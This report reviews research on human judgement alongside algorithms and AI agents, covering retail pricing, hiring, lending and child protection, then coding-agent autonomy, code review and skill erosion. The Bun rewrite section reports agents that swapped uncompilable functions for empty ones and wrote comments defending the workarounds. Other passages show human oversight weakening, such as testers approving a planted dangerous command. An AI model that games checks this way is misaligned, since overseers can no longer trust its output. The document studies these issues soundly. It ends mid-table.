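The managers' decisions fitted the old rule. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were more likely to depart from the recommendation when a product would take longer to sell out and when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers with many prices to set tended, if anything, to leave more of them to the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca didn't measure whether each override made or lost money, so a few may have rested on good local knowledge. But local knowledge wouldn't explain why the overrides followed the old rule so closely.

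Zara first added the revenue measure that the software was trying to maximise to managers' screens, but this had no significant effect. It later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. Together, the two changes raised acceptance of the software's recommendations at franchises by 9.5 percentage points from a baseline of 46.4%, and overall revenue also rose. Managers who had ignored the revenue measure began to use it once they could interpret it. Managers still made the decisions, and those at franchises still rejected more than four recommendations in ten after the changes.

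*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on ordering stock, found that store managers repeatedly delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't.

### A model of each salesperson

Private information might be more useful in sales, where prices depend on conversations with customers. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with an American company that cuts aluminium and steel and sells them to local industrial firms. Its salespeople quote a price for each order. A salesperson might learn on the phone that a customer needs the metal urgently and will pay more for it, information that no database records.

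The researchers used judgemental bootstrapping to build a model of each salesperson from her own past prices. For eight working days, the company's sales software showed the model's price for a random selection of more than 2,000 quotes. The salesperson entered her own price first, then saw the model's price and could change hers or keep it. Profit was 11% higher on the quotes for which she saw the model's price. She already had all the information the model used, so the benefit probably came from making her more consistent.

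Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then used a model of customer demand to simulate letting the software set prices itself. Profit would have risen by 4.9% if the software had priced every quote, and by 7.8% if another model had decided whether the salesperson or the model of her should price each quote. These estimates aren't comparable with the 11% gain from advice, which comes from real sales, because they depend on assumptions about how customers would have responded.

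In the simulation, people priced the complicated quotes, such as those for many items or for metal that needed processing. Karlinsky Shichor (2018) concluded in an earlier version of the research, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, that people should also price uncommon products and quotes for unfamiliar clients. A model built from a salesperson's past prices has little data on such cases, just as the car-parts software had little data on new parts. The salespeople seemed to sense this. They didn't often take the model's advice, but they took it more often for frequent customers and for products they sold regularly.

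### Where managers' knowledge pays

The software has few earlier examples of new car parts, unfamiliar clients and unusual orders, and a manager can learn something about them by talking to somebody. This is roughly what the informational argument predicts, but such cases are a small part of a manager's work, and in most of the companies managers overrode the software far more widely. They do know some things that the system doesn't, but they are much worse at recognising when they have no extra information.

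A company can often recognise for its managers when an override or a price set by a person would be worth having. The age of a part, the number of times a client has ordered before, the size of a change and the software's own forecast all helped to predict this, and a company can know each of them before the decision takes effect. It could therefore let managers overrule the software freely on new products and ask for written reasons on old ones. It would have to be careful about publishing the rule, because if planners learn that the company accepts large changes and rejects small ones, some will make their small changes larger.

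The trials may have missed effects that take longer to appear. When a pharmacy chain let its store managers set prices, they didn't start doing so for two months, according to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*. They then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs, and the chain lost sales and revenue, especially where managers had little experience. A trial as short as Zalando's would have recorded no effect. Overrides can also affect the software's later recommendations, because it learns from sales at the prices managers chose, according to a theoretical paper summarised in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), from the consultancy CRA. A test that blocks overrides for two weeks misses most of this effect.

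The evidence also comes from few companies. They include two fashion retailers and one metals firm, and the research on car parts may all come from a single retailer. Much of the software is old. Zara's dates from 2008, and the forecasts that Fildes and Goodwin studied in 2007 mostly extended past sales. Better software should leave managers less to add. Columbia Business School's *Dealing Data* similarly reports that price discretion in car loans is worth most where head office set poor prices to begin with. None of these trials gave the software the buyers' emails, so we can't tell from them how much of the suppliers' information a language model could pick up.

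Kushwaha and Kesavan have suggested that the car-parts retailer's buyers should choose which products the chain carries, while the software decides how much of each to send to each store. The buyers would give up thousands of small decisions that they made badly, and would have more time to negotiate with suppliers and look for promising new parts. Unlike the bank that replaced its analysts with a committee, the retailer would leave judgement with the same people, because they know the suppliers.

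## Hiring, lending and casework

Sales records provided most of the information the retailers' software needed. In hiring, lending and social work, someone first has to gather information about a person, and whoever gathers it has usually made the decision too. Software can now do one of these jobs and leave the other to people.

### Interviews by an AI, offers by people

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this division of work at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs, of which 67,056 were eligible. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 60% of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 20% to an interview with a human recruiter. The other 20% could choose either type of interview.

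The voice agent combined a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would decide whether to hire them. The agent and the recruiters worked from the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language test and an analytical test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

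When the firm asked its recruiters to predict the results, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own, and 48% expected fewer of the people the AI interviewed to stay in the job. The table shows outcomes per 1,000 applicants who had no choice of interviewer.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Accepted it | 81 | 90 |
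| Started work | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number still employed after a month by 17%. Of those offered a job after an AI interview, 68% started work, compared with 65% after a human one. About 82% of those who started in each group lasted a month. These figures suggest that recruiters had not simply become more generous, since that should have made the extra hires less reliable.

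A month is a short time over which to measure retention, and people who stay don't necessarily work well. In a revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the experiment, but he and Henkel had registered the study in advance, and the main comparisons are simple counts.

### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

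Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to the voice agent collecting more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Its applicants also showed more of the speech patterns associated with offers in human interviews, such as longer exchanges with the interviewer. In the 2026 version, they argue that the agent reduced the variation caused by many recruiters each interviewing in their own way. This extends the earlier argument for consistency from weighing information to gathering it.

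The transcripts offer another possible explanation. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the agent did so in about 7%. A recruiter who ends an interview early has already made a decision, although her formal role at that stage is to gather information. The agent left more of these decisions to the later review. Perhaps some of the extra hires were people whom a recruiter would have dismissed too quickly.

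Using an AI interviewer also separated interviewing from assessment. Recruiters assessed the interviews they had conducted themselves, but when the agent conducted the interview, the recruiter who assessed it had never spoken to the applicant. Splitting these tasks between two people might have had some of the same benefits. AI interviews also took place sooner, which matters when applicants are applying to several firms at once. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* concludes that AI agents are better than people at detecting signals relevant to hiring. This slightly overstates the result, because the agent only asked the questions and people still had to recognise the signals in the answers.

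Interview questions that work well for a call-centre job may not suit other jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, warns that a fluent conversation can reward a way of speaking unrelated to the work. Speaking well is a large part of customer service, but an accountant could reasonably object to the same interview.

### How recruiters used interviews they hadn't conducted

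The recruiters made real decisions. The agent gave them no recommendation to approve, and those who made few offers after their own interviews also made few after the AI's (the correlation was 0.87). On average, recruiters scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own (2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90), because they gave more middling scores and fewer low ones.

However, recruiters relied less on interview scores when the agent had conducted the interview. Among applicants who came to the firm's offices, an interview score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) was associated with a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of an offer if a recruiter had conducted the interview, and an increase of about 7 points if the agent had. Recruiters gave somewhat more weight to the language test instead. The change was greatest among recruiters who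 considered interviews more important than tests.

If the AI's interviews contained more information, this looks like a mistake, like that of the radiologists who gave too little weight to the AI's predictions. It could also be sensible caution about a conversation the recruiter had only heard on a recording. Or recruiters may have made up their minds during their own interviews and then chosen scores to match, which would make those scores look more influential than they were. Jabarian and Henkel can't tell which weighting was best, because no group of applicants received offers by a fixed formula.

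The experiment shows that the firm could automate the interview and leave recruiters with a real decision. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the firm needed recruiters to make that decision. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own. A firm with thousands of recordings to review will therefore be tempted to have software summarise or score them.

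PSG's recruiters had to assess the interview themselves. Automating that assessment would put them in a position more like that of the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, who had software to help with the assessment and became careless when the AI was high-quality. Automation might still be worthwhile, since *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments of applicants and none of them in an AI's. An employer in Europe that also automated the offer would run into the legal limits on automated decisions about people.

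### The applicants' side

Applicants mostly didn't mind being interviewed by an AI. They accepted offers at similar rates after either kind of interview and said they were about equally likely to recommend the firm, although they found the AI less natural. In a survey completed by only 14% of those invited, 3.3% of applicants reported sex discrimination after an AI interview and 6% after a human one. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% ended because the system failed.

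Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI, perhaps because it could interview them straight away. Those who chose the AI scored lower on both tests than those who chose a recruiter. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, later research with the same firm found that offering the choice, rather than assigning everyone an interviewer, benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. An employer might offer the choice out of respect for applicants without realising that it affects who gets the jobs.

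### Managers who overrule a hiring test

PSG's recruiters had new information but no recommendation. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied nearly the opposite arrangement in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). Companies filling low-skilled service jobs gave applicants a test that predicted how suitable they were, but managers could hire someone with a worse result over someone with a better one. Managers who did this more often ended up with worse hires, as measured by how long the new workers stayed.

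These managers could meet the applicants and notice things the test had missed. If they had mostly used that opportunity well, those who made the most exceptions should have had the best hires. They did not, which is strong evidence against broad discretion, though not against every exception. A manager who overrules the test thirty times may still be right five times, as the car-parts buyers were about new products. The study also compared managers rather than accepting or blocking overrides at random, so other differences between the managers could explain part of the gap.

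The managers may also have had an aim other than retention, such as hiring people who would get on with the team. Like the bank that cared about deposits, the company can check this only if it writes that aim down and measures it.

### Bargaining over car loans

Discretion appeared to do better in American car loans. One lender's head office set list prices, but salespeople at local dealerships could negotiate a different price with each customer. Robert Phillips, Serdar Simsek and Garrett van Ryzin used the lender's records to estimate that salespeople raised profit by about 10% on average compared with the list prices, according to Columbia Business School.

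The researchers then estimated that head office could have made up to 27% more profit than the salespeople did by using the information it already had to set a separate price for each market. If the list prices would have earned £100, the salespeople earned about £110 and head office's market prices might have earned up to £140.

So the salespeople were partly making up for a crude price list. That was useful, but a company that measured only the 10% would have concluded that local judgement was the best source of profit. The higher figure is an estimate for prices the lender never charged, and the research didn't test whether salespeople could have improved on those prices too.

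The salespeople were also judging how much a customer would pay, unlike a loan officer who thinks an applicant will repay despite a poor score. When salespeople judge this correctly, the lender gains at the borrower's expense, and a borrower who dislikes haggling may pay more than an equally reliable neighbour. The study therefore provides evidence about discretion over the price of a loan, but very little about discretion over who gets one.

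### A risk score for social workers

The comparison most favourable to people who work with a score comes from outside business, in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to discuss calls to a child-protection hotline, and they can send an investigator to about 30% of the families. In a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether the team could see a risk score for the children in a household.

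The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years, from below 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. The model used several hundred facts, mostly about the household's earlier contact with child protection. Workers could already look up nearly all of these. The model did not use the new allegation, which a member of the team read aloud before anyone checked the score.

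When the score was available, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children, compared with 166 per 1,000 in the control group. The injury figure alone is uncertain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. But all six hospital measures that Grimon and Mills chose in advance moved in the same direction, and an index of harm combining them improved by slightly more than chance would easily explain.

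The teams chose different children to investigate from among those with similar scores. Surprisingly, they didn't investigate more families, or investigate children with high scores more often. The children they passed over suffered less harm afterwards than those the control teams passed over. Investigators, who hadn't seen the score, found an injured child in about 11% of the cases they visited, up from 6%.

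In an invented example, a girl has a score of 17 because of several old reports about her father. A teacher calls today to say that the girl has missed a dental appointment. If the father moved out two years ago, the team may reasonably leave the family alone. If he moved back in last week, the same call and score could justify a visit. The model gives both cases the same score, but someone who knows how the household has changed can distinguish them.

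The teams' notes suggest that they did pay more attention to such changes. With the score available, they were about four percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children in the family, and more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits came mostly in difficult cases, where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could focus on what the current allegation meant in light of it, but the researchers can't rule out that seeing any score simply reminded the teams to consider the past.

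They also compared the teams with a rule that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Nobody had used this rule, so they had to make assumptions, and chose ones that favoured it. For instance, if workers had investigated a child and the rule would not have, they assumed the child would have been just as well off without a visit. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the teams still did slightly better than the rule, though the difference was within the margin of error. This is decent evidence that the workers contributed something, but not proof that they outperformed the algorithm.

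The rule would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than the teams carried out. Workers had been investigating Black children with low scores far more often than other children with similar scores. Seeing the score seems to have corrected this habit, as the gap largely disappeared, but the whole trial included only 170 Black children.

The workers had an advantage partly because of how the model was designed. The county's partners limited its data and kept it simple, using a form of regression trained on cases from 2010 to 2014. The model also couldn't use the text of new allegations, which wasn't available on the state's servers. A current language model could read the allegation together with the old files and might notice that the father had moved back in. The teams would then need other information, perhaps from visiting the family, to improve on the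 software as much as they did here.

### What makes the results differ

| Decision | Who or what gathers the facts | What the decision-maker has | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre hiring | An AI voice agent | Recording, transcript and test results | Starting work and staying a month |
| Hiring with a job test | The test and the manager | A test result and her own impression | How long workers stay |
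| Car loans | Head office and the salesperson | A list price and the customer in person | The lender's profit |
| Child protection | Hotline staff and the team | The allegation, the family's records and a score | Later visits to hospital |

Whoever gathers the information can settle a case before the official decision, as PSG's recruiters did when they ended interviews early. An AI interviewer can do the same if it chooses which topics to pursue. PSG's recruiters could check the recording to see what the AI interviewer had asked. If they had received only a summary, they could not have noticed that it had left out a question it should have asked.

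Information from outside the system seems to improve people's decisions when it is a fact that bears directly on the outcome, and to make them worse when it is an impression that only feels informative. The hiring managers could meet their applicants and still did worse the more often they overruled the test. The social workers usually hadn't met the family that morning, but they had a specific allegation, which the model lacked. They also had to agree with their colleagues, which may have restrained anyone with an odd hunch, although Grimon and Mills couldn't compare teams with individuals.

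The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a tool helps. If the county had judged the tool by whether workers investigated more of the children with high scores, it would have concluded that the workers were ignoring it. Hospital records showed a benefit because they measured what the county wanted for the children, whereas the model predicted foster care. A child can be at high risk but gain little from another visit, perhaps because an investigator came last month.

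All of these systems are older than today's models. The car-loan research appeared in 2014 and the hiring-test research in 2018, so they are better guides to how people use discretion than to how well software can now predict. The voice agent dates from early 2025, and its successors may well fail in fewer than 7% of interviews. A better voice agent wouldn't settle whether PSG's recruiters should still make the offers. To find out, the firm would have to let a fixed rule decide for a random group of applicants and compare how those hires did in the job with how the recruiters' hires did.

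## What people decide when AI agents do the work

PSG's voice agent asked the questions and left the offers to recruiters. An AI agent can also carry out its own decisions, so a company that uses one has to decide what role people will now have. Suppose the food wholesaler asks an agent to reduce its overdue debts. The agent reads the accounts and emails, finds 60 restaurants that pay late, writes to them, offers some a payment plan and stops credit for others. An account manager could approve every email and every change to an account. She could approve a plan at the start, then watch and step in if something looks wrong. Or she could set limits, such as requiring a phone call before the agent stops a restaurant's credit, and read the results the next day.

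The best measurements of these arrangements come from software development, because agents are still rare in other work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

### From approving steps to interrupting

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. It originally asked users to approve each action unless they turned these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

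These two findings are compatible. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, she moves from in the loop to on the loop, and interrupting becomes her main way to correct it. The extra interruptions suggest that some experienced users are still watching, but they don't show that those users step in at the right moments. Some of the change may also come from users getting round to changing a default they never liked, rather than from greater trust.

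The longest uninterrupted agent runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Staff might intervene less because the agent has improved or because they have stopped paying attention. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a vendor's own data on Claude Code, classifies more than 80% of long runs as having little supervision.

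### Plans and permission requests

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users to approve each action. By default, an automated check now lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user to approve the action. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent can't make progress, the user goes back to approving actions. Corporate customers could still choose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and needn't follow from its abilities. Anthropic's change is a good example because a new default setting changed what users do.

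Anthropic's reason, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), was that users approved 97% of the requests. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are for harmless commands. So the company hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no work of their own at risk, and Anthropic was defending a product decision, so programmers at work may do better. But the fall during a session is what one would expect from the claims reviewer with too many files.

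Users behave differently when the agent shows them a plan before starting, rejecting 39% of plans. They can judge a plan by what they want, which they know better than the agent does, whereas a permission request mostly requires them to check a technical detail that is nearly always fine. Nobody has established how many of the rejected plans were bad, but users evidently don't approve plans automatically.

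*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested where human input helps most. Its agents take a research idea, run experiments and write a paper. The researchers tried seven levels of human involvement on the same ten machine learning topics, and counted a paper as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The table shows four of these levels.

| Human involvement | Valid papers from ten topics | Acceptable papers | Average score |
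|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Six important decision points | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Approval at every stage | 10 | 5 | 5.2 |

Liu and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 87.5% with human input at the six decision points, but that leaves out two topics on which the agents produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, seven papers were accepted, compared with five when people approved every stage, and that difference could easily be chance. The gap in average scores is larger. The researchers think approvals at unimportant stages added noise without adding information.

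On one topic, the agents working alone compared eight ways of testing a model and reported zero bias for all eight. An automatic check for invented numbers passed this result because the experiment had produced those zeros. With human guidance, the agents had to check whether the methods gave different results at all, and the second paper contained a usable comparison. A person judged that, in this case, the correct numbers didn't answer the question, and did so without approving any individual step.

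### What to build and how to build it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures the division of work more directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

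This is some of the best evidence for the view that judgement moves to another stage, but counting decisions gives each one the same weight. At the wholesaler, choosing which debts to pursue would count as planning and wording a letter as execution, yet one badly worded letter could lose the company its largest customer. The analysis also leaves out sessions in which nobody interacts with the agent. Anthropic says these are a substantial share of use, and people presumably decide least in them.

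Sessions were also more likely to succeed when the user knew more about the task. When the user seemed to be a novice, 15% of sessions ended in a success that was confirmed in the record, for example by passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Each instruction from an expert also led to more than twice as many actions as one from a novice. Anthropic judged expertise by the task, so an accountant who has never used a programming language counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles the books. This knowledge of the subject mattered more than a background in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a confirmed success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

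A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well. If the pattern is real, though, the account manager who knows the restaurants should be better at directing a debt-collection agent than a programmer who doesn't. That would be more encouraging for caseworkers than the example of the bank's committee, as long as their employer lets them instruct the agent.

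### Twice as much code

These figures describe individual users, but in a company someone else usually checks the work. A developer submits a change as a "pull request", colleagues review it, and one of them merges it into the company's code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double the number of changes they merged within a year.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before the target, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The paper attributes a roughly 1.5-fold rise to the AI tools, but this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using them.

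The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. For every 100 pull requests at the old volume, there were about 310 at the new one, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
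| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, so they hadn't stopped reviewing. But approvals without comment nearly tripled, and changes that no person looked at rose ninefold. Automated reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from 19% at the start. As with the claims reviewer, an approval without comment doesn't show whether anyone read the change.

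The company's code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality here, since the company had changed how it decided what to merge. None of these measures would detect code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years.

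Human review may have been catching few errors, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same ones. The company could find out by having people check a random sample of the changes that now skip human review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same pattern in 224 organisations. A second person reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. Agents can't fully explain these low rates, because the rate for fleet operators was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

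Studies of individual changes seem to disagree. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than changes written by people. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as similar changes by the same developer in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments. The company had too few reviewers to cover all changes, but they didn't neglect the AI-written ones in particular.

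### One engineer and 64 agents

A company with too few reviewers can also change what they review. Jarred Sumner did this when he used agents to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in another programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 automated workflows that ran for 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an Anthropic model before its release.

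| Stage | What Sumner did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Chose to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, and spent three hours discussing rules for the translation | Wrote down the rules and proposed how to manage memory |
| Trial | Limited it to three of 1,448 files | Translated the files and reviewed one another's work |
| Main run | Read the output and changed the instructions when a problem appeared | Wrote, reviewed and corrected the code |
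| Acceptance | Confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program and merged the new code | Fixed failures until every test passed |

The final change added just over a million lines. Reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would have taken Sumner more than 11 days. He compared much of the new code with the old by hand, but he relied mostly on other copies of Claude. At least two checked each piece of code. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

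When something went wrong, Sumner usually corrected the process rather than the code. Early on, agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that put aside or discarded unsaved changes, so he banned those commands. Later, some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full translation took about two days and that none of it compiled at that point. Sumner therefore used most of his judgement to work out what the agents were doing wrong in general.

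The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since corrected. One of the new bugs cut the number of long file names the program could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests didn't catch this, but real projects exceeded the limit.

Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers a year, and puts the cost of the models at about $165,000. But he had two advantages that most managers lack. First, the old program showed what the new one should do, and a test suite with more than a million checks could confirm most of it. The wholesaler has no test for whether its agent treated a restaurant reasonably. Second, Sumner could keep the new code out of the released version until he was satisfied, whereas the wholesaler cannot take back a letter withdrawing a customer's credit once she has read it.

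### What companies report about themselves

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and OpenAI measures whether anyone had to step in, while the other company measures who leads the work. OpenAI's figure is more informative about people's contribution, although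 it doesn't distinguish a researcher who rescued an experiment from one who answered a trivial question.

Surveys cover far more companies in much less detail. Roy (2026), an analyst at S&P Global, reports that 46% of organisations use AI for "decision optimisation", meaning software that finds the best action for a given objective within constraints such as a budget. Only 22% have a fully automated deployment, which runs with minimal or no routine human involvement. Roy doesn't say whether that is 22% of all organisations, which would be nearly half of the users, or 22% of users, which would be about 10% of all organisations. Roy also gives no sample size, and reports that 36% of enterprises fully automate financial transactions, which is hard to reconcile with the 22% unless the questions had different definitions or different respondents.

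Roy suggests that companies keep people involved partly because they don't trust the software. Only 17% fully trust their own AI's predictions, down from a quarter in 2023. That distrust may explain why a company has a reviewer, but the reviewer may not have time to act on it.

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. In the same survey, 37% reported any effect on earnings. The figures for scaling up don't show which steps people are involved in, because a company could be scaling up agents that need approval at every step or agents that need none.

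Workers' own accounts have a similar weakness. *AI isn't replacing human decision-making at work just yet* (Goforth, 2026) describes a survey by the careers site Resume Now in which only 7% of workers said they relied most on AI or automated systems for urgent, high-stakes decisions. A claims reviewer who approves 580 recommendations with one click might sincerely say she relies on her own judgement, and her employer would truthfully report a human in the loop. Neither answer shows whether she changed anything. A survey would measure this better by asking workers how many of the system's actions they reversed last month and how those cases turned out.

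## Whether the skill of judging survives

A worker who reverses a system's actions must know enough to doubt them, and she may lose some of that knowledge after years of leaving such decisions to the system. Keeping people involved, whether in each case or at another stage, depends on their still being able to judge. Bainbridge doubted as early as 1983 that plant operators would keep that ability.

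An organisation can lose the skill of judging in two ways. Experienced people forget how to do a task because they no longer do it, and newcomers never learn it because software now handles the routine cases on which their older colleagues learned. The second is harder to notice because nobody's work gets worse.

### An accounting firm without its software

Both routes appear in a case from Northern Europe. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed 13 people at an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, and three outside experts. The researchers hadn't planned to study lost skills, but the subject came up when accountants complained about the extra work they had after the firm withdrew a program.

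The program had tracked clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. In an invented example, a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, at €10,000 a year, but the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. It deducts €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years the tax deductions are €23,750 ahead of the accounts. An accountant has to track this difference for every asset. If nobody does so for several years, the source of a mismatch is hard to find.

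Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. The new program did the calculations and produced a report that looked just like the tax form, though the accountants remained legally responsible for it. The program hardly ever made a mistake, which is largely why nobody noticed how dependent on it the accountants had become. The tax agency had often queried their reports but now seldom did. When a query arrived, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer into her reply. The accountants stopped checking the reports before sending them, and although the program could show how it had reached a figure, they rarely looked.

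As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. But it only encouraged the others to attend outside courses, and nobody tested what they knew. An accountant whom the researchers call Amy often stopped listening during the internal sessions because the program already took care of the rules. As long as the reports were right, managers saw no reason to require more.

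In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT, without realising how much the old program did. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets, and the colleague who had kept up with the rules soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax deductions and the accounts, and Amy said they hadn't known that anyone should. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's supplier to correct the figures.

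Sue, an accountant who had been at the firm since well before 2008, had become unsure how to do the work. Amy and another colleague, Mary, had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points.

Nobody tested the accountants in 2008, so the researchers had to rely partly on what people remembered. Some of the difficulty came from losing a good tool, since anyone would be slower with a spreadsheet. But slowness doesn't explain why accountants left out a step they didn't know existed, and clients and the tax agency, not the researchers, found the errors. The case is good evidence that such a loss of skill can happen, though we can't tell from one firm how often it does.

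The accountants did recover the skill. The firm made training compulsory, ran workshops on example cases and had its staff write manuals. The staff also worked out from old files how the program had reached its figures. By mid-2017 they had clearly improved. There was no comparison group, so no one can tell which step helped most. However, the training the firm offered before 2015 had little effect. This time staff had to attend, and they needed what they learned to do their jobs.

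### Colonoscopies without AI

Hospitals can measure a skill more directly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A standard measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

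| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
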